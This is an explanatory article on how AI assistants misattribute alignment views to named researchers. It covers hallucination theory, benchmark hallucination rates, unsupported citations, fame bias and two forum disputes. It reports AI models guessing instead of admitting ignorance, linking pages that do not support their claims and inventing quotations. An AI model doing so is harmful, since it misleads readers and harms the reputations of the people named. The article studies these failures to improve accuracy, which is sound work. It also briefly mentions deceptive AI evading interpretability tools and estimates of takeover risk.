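# Attributing alignment positions to named researchers and organizations

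## What an attribution says, and why a small field is a hard case

In debates about AI alignment, attribution means saying which person or organization holds a given view. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, and the people who study it disagree about how hard it is and whether their current methods will be enough. An AI assistant explaining one of these disagreements can name the people on each side or describe only their positions. Journalists and encyclopedia editors face the same choice, but it is harder in alignment because so few people work in the field. Many readers know the people an assistant might name, and a mistake can reach those people's colleagues, funders and employers.

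### One question, three answers

Suppose a reader asks whether today's alignment methods will still work on AI systems much more capable than today's.

An answer without names might say that some researchers expect the methods to carry over, since they have worked better than expected so far and developers can correct mistakes from one model to the next. Others expect the methods to break down once a system does things that people cannot follow, because the methods rely on people checking the results. This answer misquotes no one, but the reader cannot tell whether "some" means half the field or two people.

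An assistant could instead give the share of researchers who hold each view. That requires a survey, and the survey questions may not quite match the reader's. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a research group, came fairly close in 2026 when it polled readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and a panel of 14 researchers. One statement in the poll was that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behavior from mechanistic interpretability tools, which researchers use to study a model's internal workings. Among forum voters, 84% agreed. The panel's average was nearly neutral, at +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5, and its responses varied widely. An assistant could report both figures, though they concern only one family of methods and the forum voters were self-selected.

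The answer is longer when it includes names. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, a news article from early 2026, reported that Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of the research groups FAR.AI and Redwood Research, thinks current strategies will be enough. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that the problem "increasingly looks solvable", but that many current approaches will not work the same way once people no longer understand what models are doing. His colleague Evan Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), called most current models "pretty well aligned" but said he was still very worried about future ones. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote in November, in the introduction to his interview *Paul Christiano*, that Christiano, the head of the Alignment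 Research Center, thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

### The parts of an attribution

Each of those named statements has seven parts: a holder, a claim, a strength of belief, conditions, a date, a capacity (whether the person speaks for themselves or for an organization) and a source. Any of them can be wrong while the others are right. As an example, we will assume that this sentence about an invented researcher, Ines Halvorsen, is true in every detail: "On a podcast in March 2026 Halvorsen, speaking for herself, said that today's alignment methods will probably fail on systems far more capable than people, unless researchers find a way to check work they cannot follow."

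| Part | The change | What is now wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | "Her co-author Pavel Renn said..." | Renn was on the same podcast and disagreed with her |
| Claim | "...will probably fail on the systems we have now" | Halvorsen thinks the methods work well on present systems |
| Strength | "...will certainly fail..." | She left room for being mistaken |
| Conditions | The "unless" clause disappears | A warning about missing research becomes a flat prediction |
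| Date | "...in March 2023..." | Her reaction to recent models looks like a forecast made before they existed |
| Capacity | "...speaking for her laboratory..." | Her employer has taken no position |
| Source | "In a paper in March 2026..." | The view is hers, but anyone who looks for the paper finds nothing |

If only the source is wrong, the sentence still attributes the view correctly, but the reader can't use the citation to check it. An error in any other part of the attribution makes it a misattribution.

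Real statements are messier than Halvorsen's. The claim in Leike's post is easy to misreport because he discusses three kinds of system. He is optimistic about current models, writing that simple interventions steer them well and that one kind of misbehavior, which Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, has been essentially zero in its tests since Claude Sonnet 4.5. But he calls aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem. He also discusses a system between the two, an automated researcher about as good as a human. He thinks it is in sight and could solve the remaining problems, if humans could solve them at all. Someone could cite the post for either "Leike thinks current methods work" or "Leike thinks current methods won't be enough," but neither reports his position.

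An attribution can have the right person, number and date but attach the number to the wrong claim. In early 2024 Hubinger gave separate probabilities for three ways training might go catastrophically wrong. He gave 5–10% to misalignment that arises from pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. He gave 10–15% to later training that accidentally selects a misaligned persona, and 20–25% to training on long tasks that rewards a model for gaining influence in the world. By November 2025 he had lowered the first figure to 1–5%, but he still considered training on long tasks the most worrying. Someone who writes that Hubinger puts the risk from misalignment at 1–5% is misattributing the number, because it covers only misalignment that arises from pretraining.

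An attribution can just as easily omit the conditions on a claim. Christiano told Patel that there is maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, on the current trajectory and if developers do not slow down. He said the risk that AI systems take over or disempower humanity within the year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers push ahead at full speed without precautions that would slow them. According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has written that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7%, but only given the political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. Without that condition, the 7% figure looks like his forecast for the world as it is.

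Christiano's case also shows why capacity belongs on the list. He joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026, and Patel noted that Christiano was speaking in the interview as a private citizen. The next day, Constantin (2026) covered his views for the news site The Next Web in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. The title is accurate about his position, but it omits his name, and someone who reads only the title could easily think the board had discussed the estimate. The title also reduces a rough comparison between 10% and 1% to a single figure.

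### Stated, implied and inferred views

These attributions all rest on what people said, or on what an interviewer or reporter wrote that they think, but much of what people say about one another's views has a weaker basis. Halvorsen stated that today's methods will probably fail on far more capable systems unless researchers learn to check work they cannot follow. It follows that a company which builds such a system with today's methods, and without that advance, will probably fail to align it. She would presumably agree, but she never said so, and people sometimes reject a consequence of their own words, or take back the words, once someone points it out. Her statement does not imply that she wants a halt to AI development, since she may expect the missing research to arrive in time. If an assistant concludes that she favors a halt from her friends' views, or from her working somewhere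 that campaigns for one, and reports this as her view, it has made an inferred attribution.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular. He thus headed off two inferences of this kind, that he approves of how OpenAI handles safety because he joined, and that he disapproves because his estimate of the risk is high. In the same post he said that the AI industry in general, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. An assistant can report both statements, but it has no basis for merging them into a verdict on OpenAI that he declined to give.

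Even a direct statement is imperfect evidence of a belief. In *Enhancing user stance detection on social media using language models*, Bhattacharya, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish a stance, which is generally a public statement of an evaluation, from an attitude, which is the private evaluation itself, and they expect the two to be related but not perfectly. That is a reason to prefer "Halvorsen said" to "Halvorsen believes". They also argue that software should infer a person's stance from traits, values and contacts as well as from messages. A researcher studying thousands of social media accounts may be able to tolerate some wrong guesses, because the aim is to find the overall pattern. But when a report attributes a position to one named person, a wrong guess is a false statement about that person.

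People inside the field also misjudge what their colleagues value. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* found that alignment researchers overestimated how much their community values high intelligence and tended to underestimate how much it values a strong work ethic and the ability to collaborate. If insiders make these mistakes, an assistant has weak grounds for inferring one researcher's opinion from the people they associate with.

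In a blog post, *The Ideological Turing Test*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2011) proposed a well-known exercise for checking whether someone understands a view they do not share. The name comes from the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in conversation. Caplan was responding to an interview with another economist, Paul Krugman, whom he read as saying that liberals can simulate conservatives but not vice versa. He suggested testing this claim. In the version quoted on the Alignment Forum's *Ideological Turing Tests* page, Caplan would enter a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals with social science doctorates. Liberal readers would question everyone for an hour and then vote on who was not really a liberal. Krugman would take the same test among libertarians.

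A simpler version is enough for attributions. The writer shows a statement of the view to people who hold it and asks whether they accept it as their own. This is a good check on the claim, its strength and its conditions, because holders quickly notice when someone has exaggerated their confidence or dropped a qualification. It doesn't check the holder, the date or the capacity, so an assistant could write a paragraph that every optimist about alignment would accept and still attribute it to a pessimist.

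### Where an assistant gets a name

Training memory is what a model can say from its training alone. During training, developers adjust billions of numerical weights until the model predicts text well, and those weights then shape its answers. Because the model does not go back to the original documents, it may connect a name with a position without having a specific page to cite. Its answer also cannot reflect anything the person wrote after the training data ends.

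Retrieval means finding and reading documents while answering, usually through a web search. The assistant can then give a date, name a source, and quote a condition word for word. The attribution still depends a great deal on which page the search finds. A search for Christiano's views in November 2026 might return the interview transcript, Patel's summary of it, or only the title of the article in The Next Web, and each would lead to a somewhat different attribution.

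### How small the field is

In September 2025, about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. These estimates come from a list of organizations, with some of the staff numbers guessed, and are probably too low. The list leaves out people who do safety work at organizations that do not call themselves safety organizations, and it includes few Chinese groups, though it probably counts too many people at some broad institutes where only a fraction of the staff work on safety. The technical side had been growing by about a fifth each year, and at that pace the whole field would have nearly 1,400 people by the end of 2026. It could be larger, since research fellowship programs alone expected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, though not all of them will stay. Even a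 few thousand people would be fewer than many large hospitals employ.

A researcher in a small field may have written only two or three things that bear on a given question, or nothing, so a single misread post can become most of what an assistant has to go on. Misreading one statement by a senior politician tends to matter less, because thousands of others are on record. More than half of the technical organizations on the 2025 list had five or fewer full-time staff, and in a group that size outsiders can easily confuse the director's opinion with the organization's.

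The people also overlap. Leike and Hubinger both work at Anthropic, and Leike is one of 19 people Hubinger thanks for discussion and comments on his post, which he adapted from an internal company document. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety. As of spring 2026 the field had only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide, so a researcher's next grant may depend on someone who has read the same assistant's answer.

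Naming people still has two benefits. Readers who see names can judge whether people formed their opinions independently or relied on one another or the same source. CaML published the names of its panel without saying who gave which answer, and even that let a commenter who knew the field point out that about five of the 14 seemed to be primarily animal welfare or digital sentience researchers. CaML accepted the point. Names also let readers follow changes of view. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a program director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer. Without his name, the two estimates would look like a disagreement between two camps.

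An assistant that attributes a position to someone may get part of the attribution wrong. It may also describe the position accurately as of the source's date, but present it as current after the person has abandoned it. Whether or not the answer is accurate, it can affect the person's reputation among colleagues who may read it, and the person will often not know that it exists.

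## How assistants attach the wrong view to a name

AI assistants misattribute views for four main reasons. They guess at facts that were rare or absent in their training data. They are much more accurate about famous people than about others. When they search the web, they sometimes cite pages that don't support what they wrote. And they can change the meaning of a view when they paraphrase it. Researchers have measured each problem to some extent, though mostly on subjects other than people's opinions.

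### Facts the training data barely covers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None searched the web. Each gave a different title and university, and all three got the title and year wrong. The same can happen with a person's opinions, because a model that has read almost nothing about what someone thinks can still write a fluent sentence about it.

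The paper also explains why this happens. Its main result concerns base models, which have had only pretraining, and facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. Knowing a thousand other people's birthdays does not help anyone work out Kalai's. For such facts, a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

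Facts that a model saw only once in training matter, even though it could memorize them, because they indicate how many facts it never saw. A birdwatcher who has recorded 100 birds, 20 of them the only one of their species on the list, should expect roughly one in five of the next birds to be a new species. Alan Turing devised this method, and it works for facts as well as birds. A base model usually guesses when asked a question its training data never answered, because it imitates ordinary text and people seldom write down that they don't know something.

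An earlier version of the result, by Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, did not cover questions put to a model or the answer "I don't know". The 2025 paper covers both. For facts without a pattern, its inequality is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- N is the number of training examples.
- s is the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by N.
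- m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has. For birthdays it is 364.
- δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is, meaning how far its confidence departs from the training data.

The inequality holds with at least 99% probability if each question has one correct answer besides "I don't know", that answer is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions, the training data contains no mistakes, and new questions come up as often as they did in training. Real training data contains mistakes, which should push error rates higher.

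The calibration term, δ, is the difference between how often the model produces answers from a certain group and how often the source of its training data does. The group contains every answer to which the model gives a probability above 1/m. Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training keeps δ small. If δ were large, the model could predict text better by raising or lowering the probabilities of the whole group together, and training tends to find such improvements.

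The proof relies on a simpler task, classifying statements as true or false. Half the statements are true and half are random false ones, and the classifier labels a statement true whenever the model assigns it more than a certain probability. Apart from small corrections, the model's rate of false output is at least twice the classifier's error rate. If a fact has no pattern and never appeared in training, the classifier cannot distinguish the true version from the false ones, so a well-calibrated model will sometimes produce the false ones.

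### A worked example with researchers' views

Suppose a model's training data contains 1,000 statements about which of 50 research approaches various alignment researchers find most promising. Of these, 800 are about well-known researchers whose answers appear repeatedly. The other 200 are each about a different lesser-known researcher, whose answer appears only once. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%.

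If new questions follow the same pattern, roughly one in five will be about a researcher whose answer the model has never seen. Even if the model remembers every answer it has seen, it can only guess at these. With 50 options, a guess is right 2% of the time, so the model will get about 19.6% of all questions wrong.

This is an estimate, and the guaranteed minimum is much weaker. With only 1,000 examples, the third term of the inequality is about 240%, so the minimum falls below zero and is uninformative. With 100 million examples, the third term shrinks to about 1.5% and the second is about 4.1%, so a perfectly calibrated model would have an error rate of at least 14.5%. The minimum also depends on the number of possible answers. If the researchers had only been asked a yes-or-no question, m would be 1 and the second term would be 200%, so the inequality would be useless however much data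 there was.

Alignment is a small field and many of its disputes come down to a few positions, so the theorem can't give an error rate for attributions. It does suggest that errors are most likely in specific details about people who have said little in public.

Opinions also follow patterns, unlike birthdays. Someone who works on interpretability probably thinks it is worth doing, and a model can use this to guess better than chance. But a guess based on someone's job is still an inferred attribution, even if it is right. Such guesses also tend to be wrong about people who disagree with most of their colleagues, and those are often the people a reader most wants to know about.

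An assistant does not have to guess. A program that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never make this kind of mistake. Such a program does not contradict the theorem, because it would be badly calibrated in the sense above. After a model's first stage of training, developers can also train it to admit ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will score higher than an equally knowledgeable one that doesn't. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, a model should guess only when it is more than 90% confident. Under that rule, an assistant that was 70% sure Halvorsen held a view would do better to leave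 her name out.

### How often current models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual recall called AA-Omniscience. The original version had 6,000 expert-level questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. One of its scores is a hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as:

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

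The rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that a model failed to get right, so it can be high even for a model that is usually correct.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is a good example. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the model had answered 67.2% of the original questions correctly, the highest share up to then, but had a hallucination rate of 72.6%. Out of 100 questions, it got about 67 right and 24 wrong, and gave a partial answer or none on the other 9. It attempted 93.4% of the questions, so about a quarter of its answers were wrong.

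In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a revised version of the benchmark. It removed questions that were public or had become too easy, corrected others and added new ones. In results from around the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 still had the highest accuracy, at 68%.

The published scores also imply that, out of 100 questions, Fable 5.1 got 68 right and about 22 wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59 right and 5 wrong. Carbon left many more questions unanswered. That seems better for questions about named people, since Fable's nine extra correct answers would come with about 17 extra false ones. By mid-November, two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, ranked first and second for accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the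 Intelligence Index* (2026).

Developers also publish hallucination rates, which can differ greatly from the figures above. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement first gave a rate of 4.2%. Fortune (2026) reported that the figure was 2% later that day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. A rate is hard to interpret without knowing which questions were used and what the developer divided by.

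AA-Omniscience tests expert knowledge, not knowledge of who holds which opinion, so its scores don't measure how often models misattribute views. But they show that the best models of late 2026 still sometimes give wrong answers when they could have declined to answer, and that models differ widely in how often they do this.

### The pull of famous names

Models recognize some researchers better than others. *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs* (Liu, Elekes and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset of 100,000 physicists to test which scientists are recognized by models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Recognition correlated strongly with measures of impact such as citations. The models were significantly worse at recognizing women and researchers from Africa, Asia and Latin America. Wikipedia may be one source of these gaps.

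In *Remembering Unequally*, Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025) asked three models to list the co-authors of 1,596 researchers without searching the web. The researchers came from ten disciplines and eight world regions, and about half were highly cited. All three models recalled significantly more of the highly cited researchers' co-authors.

The researchers' explanation is that an influential paper appears in many reference lists, so a model repeatedly sees the same names together. The pattern had exceptions, such as clinical medicine, where they found no significant difference between the two groups.

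These scores probably make the models look more reliable than they are. They measure the share of a person's real co-authors that appear in the model's list, with no deduction for invented ones, so a list of ten real and ten invented co-authors scores the same as a list of only the ten real ones. The researchers also left out answers in which the model declined to answer or gave a list with no support in the reference data.

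The reference data was uneven, since Google Scholar listed an average of about 15 co-authors per person and OpenAlex listed about 172. The gap between highly cited and less cited researchers appeared with both databases, so it is the more trustworthy finding. All the models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may recognize more people.

So a model will probably report Halvorsen's views more accurately if she is famous. It might also credit her with other people's views, but that is a separate error that neither study tested for. Both studies started with a name and checked what a model could report about that person. When someone asks an assistant who made a particular argument, the model has to start with the argument and find the name.

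Fame might lead an assistant to credit the wrong person with an argument. Suppose Renn was the first to make an argument, in a blog post that few people read, and Halvorsen later described it on a popular podcast. Most of the text about the argument will then mention Halvorsen, and some of it will not mention Renn. A model trained on that text would probably learn to associate the argument with Halvorsen. If it then attributed the argument to her, it would deprive Renn of credit and might also misstate Halvorsen's view, since she could have described the argument without agreeing with it.

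This is an inference from how models learn. Someone could test it fairly easily by collecting arguments that first appeared in little-read work, asking models who made each one, and counting how often they name a better-known person who discussed it.

### Retrieval and unsupported citations

Retrieval helps with rare facts, because an assistant that learned nothing about Renn in training can find his post and read it. But it brings new errors, since the assistant can pick the wrong pages or lose track of who said what in them.

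Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured how often citations support the claims they are attached to. They had 14 models with web search write reports with links in response to research questions. Software matched each claim with its link, opened the page, and checked whether the link worked. Another language model, which the researchers had calibrated by manually reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, then judged whether the page was about the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the claim.

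For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and over 80% of the linked pages were on topic. But the pages supported only 39% of the claims for GPT-5 Mini, the lowest share, and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, the highest. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% of its pages were on topic, yet fewer than half of its claims had support.

The other claims were not necessarily false, because a claim also failed if the page did not mention it or the judge was uncertain. Some of these claims may have been true but linked to the wrong page. The software also applied a link at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, so it may have counted some sentences that the link was not meant to support.

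When a cited page doesn't support an attribution, the error may be only in the source, or the person may never have held the view. The reader can't tell which without reading the page closely, and may not bother, because the link works and leads to a page on the right topic.

The study also tested whether more research helps. The researchers limited two models to different numbers of tool calls, meaning actions such as searching the web. This is the share of claims that the cited pages supported:

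| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The paper reports an average fall of about 42 percentage points, which it writes as 42%. GPT-5.4 fell by 62 points and Opus 4.6 by 22. The figures for two tool calls may be based on few claims, since a model can't cite much after so little searching. But both models also did much worse at 150 calls than at 10. In every test, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic, so a reader who checked only those things would not have noticed the decline.

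Onweller and colleagues suspect that a model is more likely to mix up facts from different sources when it has a lot of material to combine. They did not test this explanation separately. If they are right, attributions would be a particular problem, because an assistant asked what alignment researchers think about a question may collect a dozen pages on the same topic, written in similar language by people who quote one another.

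Renn might spend three paragraphs of a post explaining Halvorsen's view before disagreeing with it. In an interview, the clearest statement of a position may come from the interviewer, asking whether the guest accepts it. An assistant that retains the sentence but not who said it or why will attribute the view to the wrong person, with a working link to a relevant page.

The models in this study came out in early 2026 or before, and current ones may do better. The large differences between models also suggest that using retrieval doesn't have to lead to low scores.

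### Paraphrases and invented quotations

An assistant may find the right page and still misreport it. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models made broader claims than the originals, even when told to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did this in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

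That study was about research findings, but summaries of opinions can go wrong in the same way. A summary of Halvorsen's podcast statement might say that she thinks alignment methods fail on advanced AI. This drops the "probably" and the "unless" clause, and it replaces "far more capable than people" with "advanced", which many readers would apply to existing systems. She would have good reason to reject the summary, even though it came from the right page and kept the general direction of her view.

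Misattribution is more serious inside quotation marks, because readers expect the words to be exact. In February 2026 the technology news site Ars Technica retracted an article that credited a software developer with quotations made up by an AI tool. The reporter said he had used AI tools to extract the developer's exact words from a blog post and ended up with paraphrases. The following month the newspaper publisher Mediahuis suspended a senior journalist over invented quotations in his newsletter. He said he had relied on AI summaries without checking them.

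Quotations are easy to check because a program can search the source for the same words, but someone has to compare a paraphrase's meaning with the original.

### Tests on political parties

Political parties are easier to test than researchers because they publish official positions. *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools Ahead of the 2025 Federal Elections in Germany* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025) examined AI tools that tell voters where the parties stand, comparing their answers with the parties' own responses to 38 statements in the Wahl-O-Mat, a well-established German voting guide. One tool's answers differed from the parties' stated positions in 25% of cases, and another's differed in more than half.

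This comes closer to measuring misattribution than the other studies do, because the holders themselves supplied the correct answers. It still doesn't establish the error rate for alignment researchers. The tools date from early 2025, and models have improved since. On the other hand, a party has a manifesto and extensive press coverage, while a researcher may have written two blog posts on a question.

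The same method would work for researchers, though. They could answer a set of questions, and someone could then ask several assistants what each researcher thinks and compare the answers.

### Why long lists of names go wrong

Even a low error rate adds up when an answer names several people. If an assistant is right about each person 95% of the time and its errors are independent, an answer that names eight people will be entirely correct about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

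| Accuracy per name | 4 names | 8 names | 12 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 28% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 54% |
| 99% | 96% | 92% | 89% |

An assistant would have to be right about each person 99.4% of the time for 95% of its eight-name answers to be free of error.

Errors are probably not independent in practice. One bad source can cause several wrong attributions in the same answer, so the errors are concentrated in fewer answers. At 95% accuracy per name, the share of eight-name answers without a mistake could range from 60%, if no answer contained more than one error, to 95%, if every answer with an error got all eight names wrong.

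The accuracy per name is also easy to overestimate, because an assistant has to get six parts of each attribution right, not counting the source. If it gets each part right 99% of the time, again independently, it gets the whole attribution right about 94% of the time. An answer with eight such attributions has no errors about 62% of the time.

An assistant will often name the best-known people first and then add others to make the answer more complete, and it is likely to be less accurate about the ones it adds. Suppose it is right 99% of the time about each of four famous researchers and 90% of the time about each of four others. An answer that names only the famous four will be free of error about 96% of the time, but an answer that names all eight will be free of error only about 63% of the time.

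## Two disputes over what named researchers believe

Alignment researchers also misstate one another's views, and some of them now ask AI assistants to check who is right. They did so in two disputes on LessWrong, a web forum where many people in the field post. The first, in September 2025, was about a philosopher's opinion of a book. The second, in April 2026, was about a loosely described group, and then about what one researcher had believed several years earlier.

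### A short review of a book

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that superintelligence built on current trends would almost certainly kill everyone, and they want a worldwide halt. In a short review on X, the philosopher Will MacAskill called the risk of AI takeover "enormously important" but found the book's arguments disappointing. He thought a global ban was extremely unlikely, could do harm if governments carried it out badly, and distracted from technical and policy work that people could already be doing.

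Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI but posts in a personal capacity, responded in a post. He took MacAskill to have some worries but to think that alignment was going well, that the leading companies were sensible, and that nobody needed to do anything special.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought this was badly wrong. As he understood it, MacAskill found the situation frightening, put the chance of AI takeover at about 5%, considered that risk much too high, and thought AI companies were handling it poorly. Shlegeris added that he wasn't sure exactly what MacAskill thought.

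When Shlegeris asked about the words "enormously important", Bensinger said the sentence had barely registered with him. He thought it might be a polite way to describe a risk of 1 in 10,000, which would still be serious for a whole society. The two men thought the phrase could fit probabilities 500 times apart. MacAskill later pointed to the 1–10% range he had given on a podcast and said it depended on what exactly one counts.

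One commenter thought that Bensinger had put too much weight on the paragraph about the ban. Bensinger replied, in *All of RobBensinger's Comments + Replies*, that he had used other passages too. He had also drawn an inference from what MacAskill left out, assuming that a reviewer who liked some of the book's policy proposals would not have rejected them so sweepingly. Shlegeris thought the omissions had a simpler explanation. Because the book emphasized the very strong claim that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely, he thought a reviewer could reasonably spend his space on that claim and not list the weaker ones he agreed with.

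Bensinger accepted that he had been overconfident and gave three reasons for the mistake. He lacked context because he had not talked to MacAskill enough or seen enough of his other writing on AI. He thought MacAskill had played down his own worries in the review. And he still associated MacAskill with an earlier outlook, in which near-term catastrophes were not much of a concern. MacAskill disputed this last point, saying that he had treated preventing near-term catastrophes as a top cause even in his 2015 book *Doing Good Better*. If so, Bensinger's impression had never been quite right. MacAskill added that he had not meant to hide anything and had stated his views clearly elsewhere.

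### Claude's opinion and MacAskill's reply

During the exchange, Shlegeris told Bensinger that he had asked AI models about the description. Working only from the review, the models had called the description inaccurate and unfair, and Claude's impression basically matched his. Shlegeris knows MacAskill and had talked to him about AI risk, so he might have been reading things into the review that a stranger would not. He took Claude's agreement as a sign that this did not fully explain his impression. He suggested that Bensinger try the same check in future.

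The check has a weakness that Shlegeris did not mention. Claude's training data very likely included some of MacAskill's other writing, so Claude was not entirely unfamiliar with him. Shlegeris also reported the verdict without quoting his question, so nobody else could see whether the wording favored one answer.

Bensinger still expected most readers of the review to come away with roughly his impression. He doubted they would learn from it that MacAskill found the situation scary or might support a slowdown. Shlegeris disagreed, but neither had checked with readers. Bensinger could be right about readers even though his description was wrong, because a review can leave readers with a false idea of what its author thinks.

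MacAskill then replied himself. He said Bensinger had misunderstood him in ways that Shlegeris and others had already pointed out, and he went through the passages he considered most seriously mistaken. The table pairs some of these passages with his answers. Bensinger said several times that his account was a best guess, but the shortened passages in the table leave this out.

| What Bensinger took MacAskill to think | MacAskill's answer | Part that went wrong |
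|---|---|---|
| Governments should more or less let superintelligence happen | He does not think that | Claim |
| Government monitoring of computing power is a bad idea | He disagrees, and likes society to have more options | Claim |
| The people who build superintelligence will use its power wisely | He expects people to mishandle the future even if alignment succeeds | Claim |
| Things will be totally fine if current trends in AI continue | Not true, though he is more optimistic than many about takeover | Strength |
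| Developers should race ahead as fast as possible | Not true, and he has written about the need to slow a later phase | Conditions |

MacAskill's position, in the last row, is the easiest to get wrong again. He said he was fairly agnostic about whether speeding up or slowing down AI development at that time would be good, and often changed his mind, but leaned towards thinking that speeding up was mildly good. He expects a later period in which AI systems do AI research and progress accelerates sharply, and he wants that period to be slower. He thought that starting it earlier would make it last longer, partly because developers would have less computing power to run it on. Reporting only his lean towards speeding up or only his wish to slow down misrepresents him.

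MacAskill also granted that some of the criticism was reasonable. He said he had poorly worded a sentence about governing computing power. He had some sympathy with the complaint that his review lacked a sense of alarm, since many of its readers would not know his broader views. He also agreed that Bensinger was partly right that MacAskill expected less acceleration than some people do. His best guess was that fully automated AI research would produce three to five years' worth of progress in one year, where others expect ten or more, though he gave a 10–20% chance to a much larger jump.

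Bensinger thought that MacAskill and others had misdescribed MIRI's position as well, and that commenters had shown little interest in this. For example, he said that the book's authors consider today's alignment research insufficient for superintelligence, while critics often report them as calling it irrelevant. MacAskill answered that he could not see how anyone could be so confident that it was insufficient. His answer disputes the view as its holders state it, which is more useful than arguing over "irrelevant".

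To try to keep his bias out of his account of the book, MacAskill gave a copy to OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and used its summary. In that summary, the authors claim that building superhuman AI would be predictably fatal and urge an immediate halt enforced worldwide. He also included a passage by the model on what readers would think the book was about, which described it more harshly as a manifesto for shutting everything down.

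A reader can check only the first summary against the book, because the second is a prediction about other people. Even for the first, having a model write it removes only the bias that comes from choosing the words. MacAskill still chose the question and decided that the answer was good enough to post. Yudkowsky and Soares were best placed to say whether the summary described their view.

### A criticism without a list of names

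In April 2026 Bensinger posted on X about what effective altruists had done badly on AI risk. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has funded much of the work on AI safety. Bensinger wrote that "Dario and a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people" seemed to hold three views. Dario is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Open Phil is Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving.

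According to the post, these people thought that AI would soon far exceed human abilities, but that good scientists should not speculate about dangers they cannot yet see. They wanted skeptics to prove that alignment was intractable, and demanded that supporters of international agreements prove that governments can coordinate. They also thought that people worried about AI should play down their concerns to build influence for later.

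Commenters disagreed about who was in the cluster. Shlegeris thought first of people who had worked on misalignment risk at Open Philanthropy around 2022, including Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, and pointed out that none of those he listed still worked there. Another commenter took the post to be mainly about Anthropic's leaders and the current heads of Coefficient Giving and the Centre for Effective Altruism. A third said they read any criticism of Open Philanthropy's thinking on AI as aimed at the former staff who wrote its best-known reports.

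The post's accuracy depended on which of these groups Bensinger meant. Shlegeris considered the view about unseen dangers a fair, if simplified, account of what Amodei and his colleague Jared Kaplan say. He rejected it as a description of the former Open Philanthropy staff, who had spent years working through the risks of superintelligence in detail. He saw some basis for accusing Anthropic, but not the former staff, of the double standard about proof. He had never felt pressure from the former staff to play down concerns, and he did not think that charge described Anthropic well either. These are Shlegeris's opinions of what other people think, and he knows the former staff much better than most readers do.

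The blogger Scott Alexander, who withdrew a claim about MIRI's strategy in the same argument, objected that Amodei had been open about the danger. He cited Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Bensinger answered that Amodei had given this number when an interviewer asked him on stage, and that few people outside the field would know what it meant. He said he was judging Anthropic's average statement, giving more weight to the ones it publicizes most.

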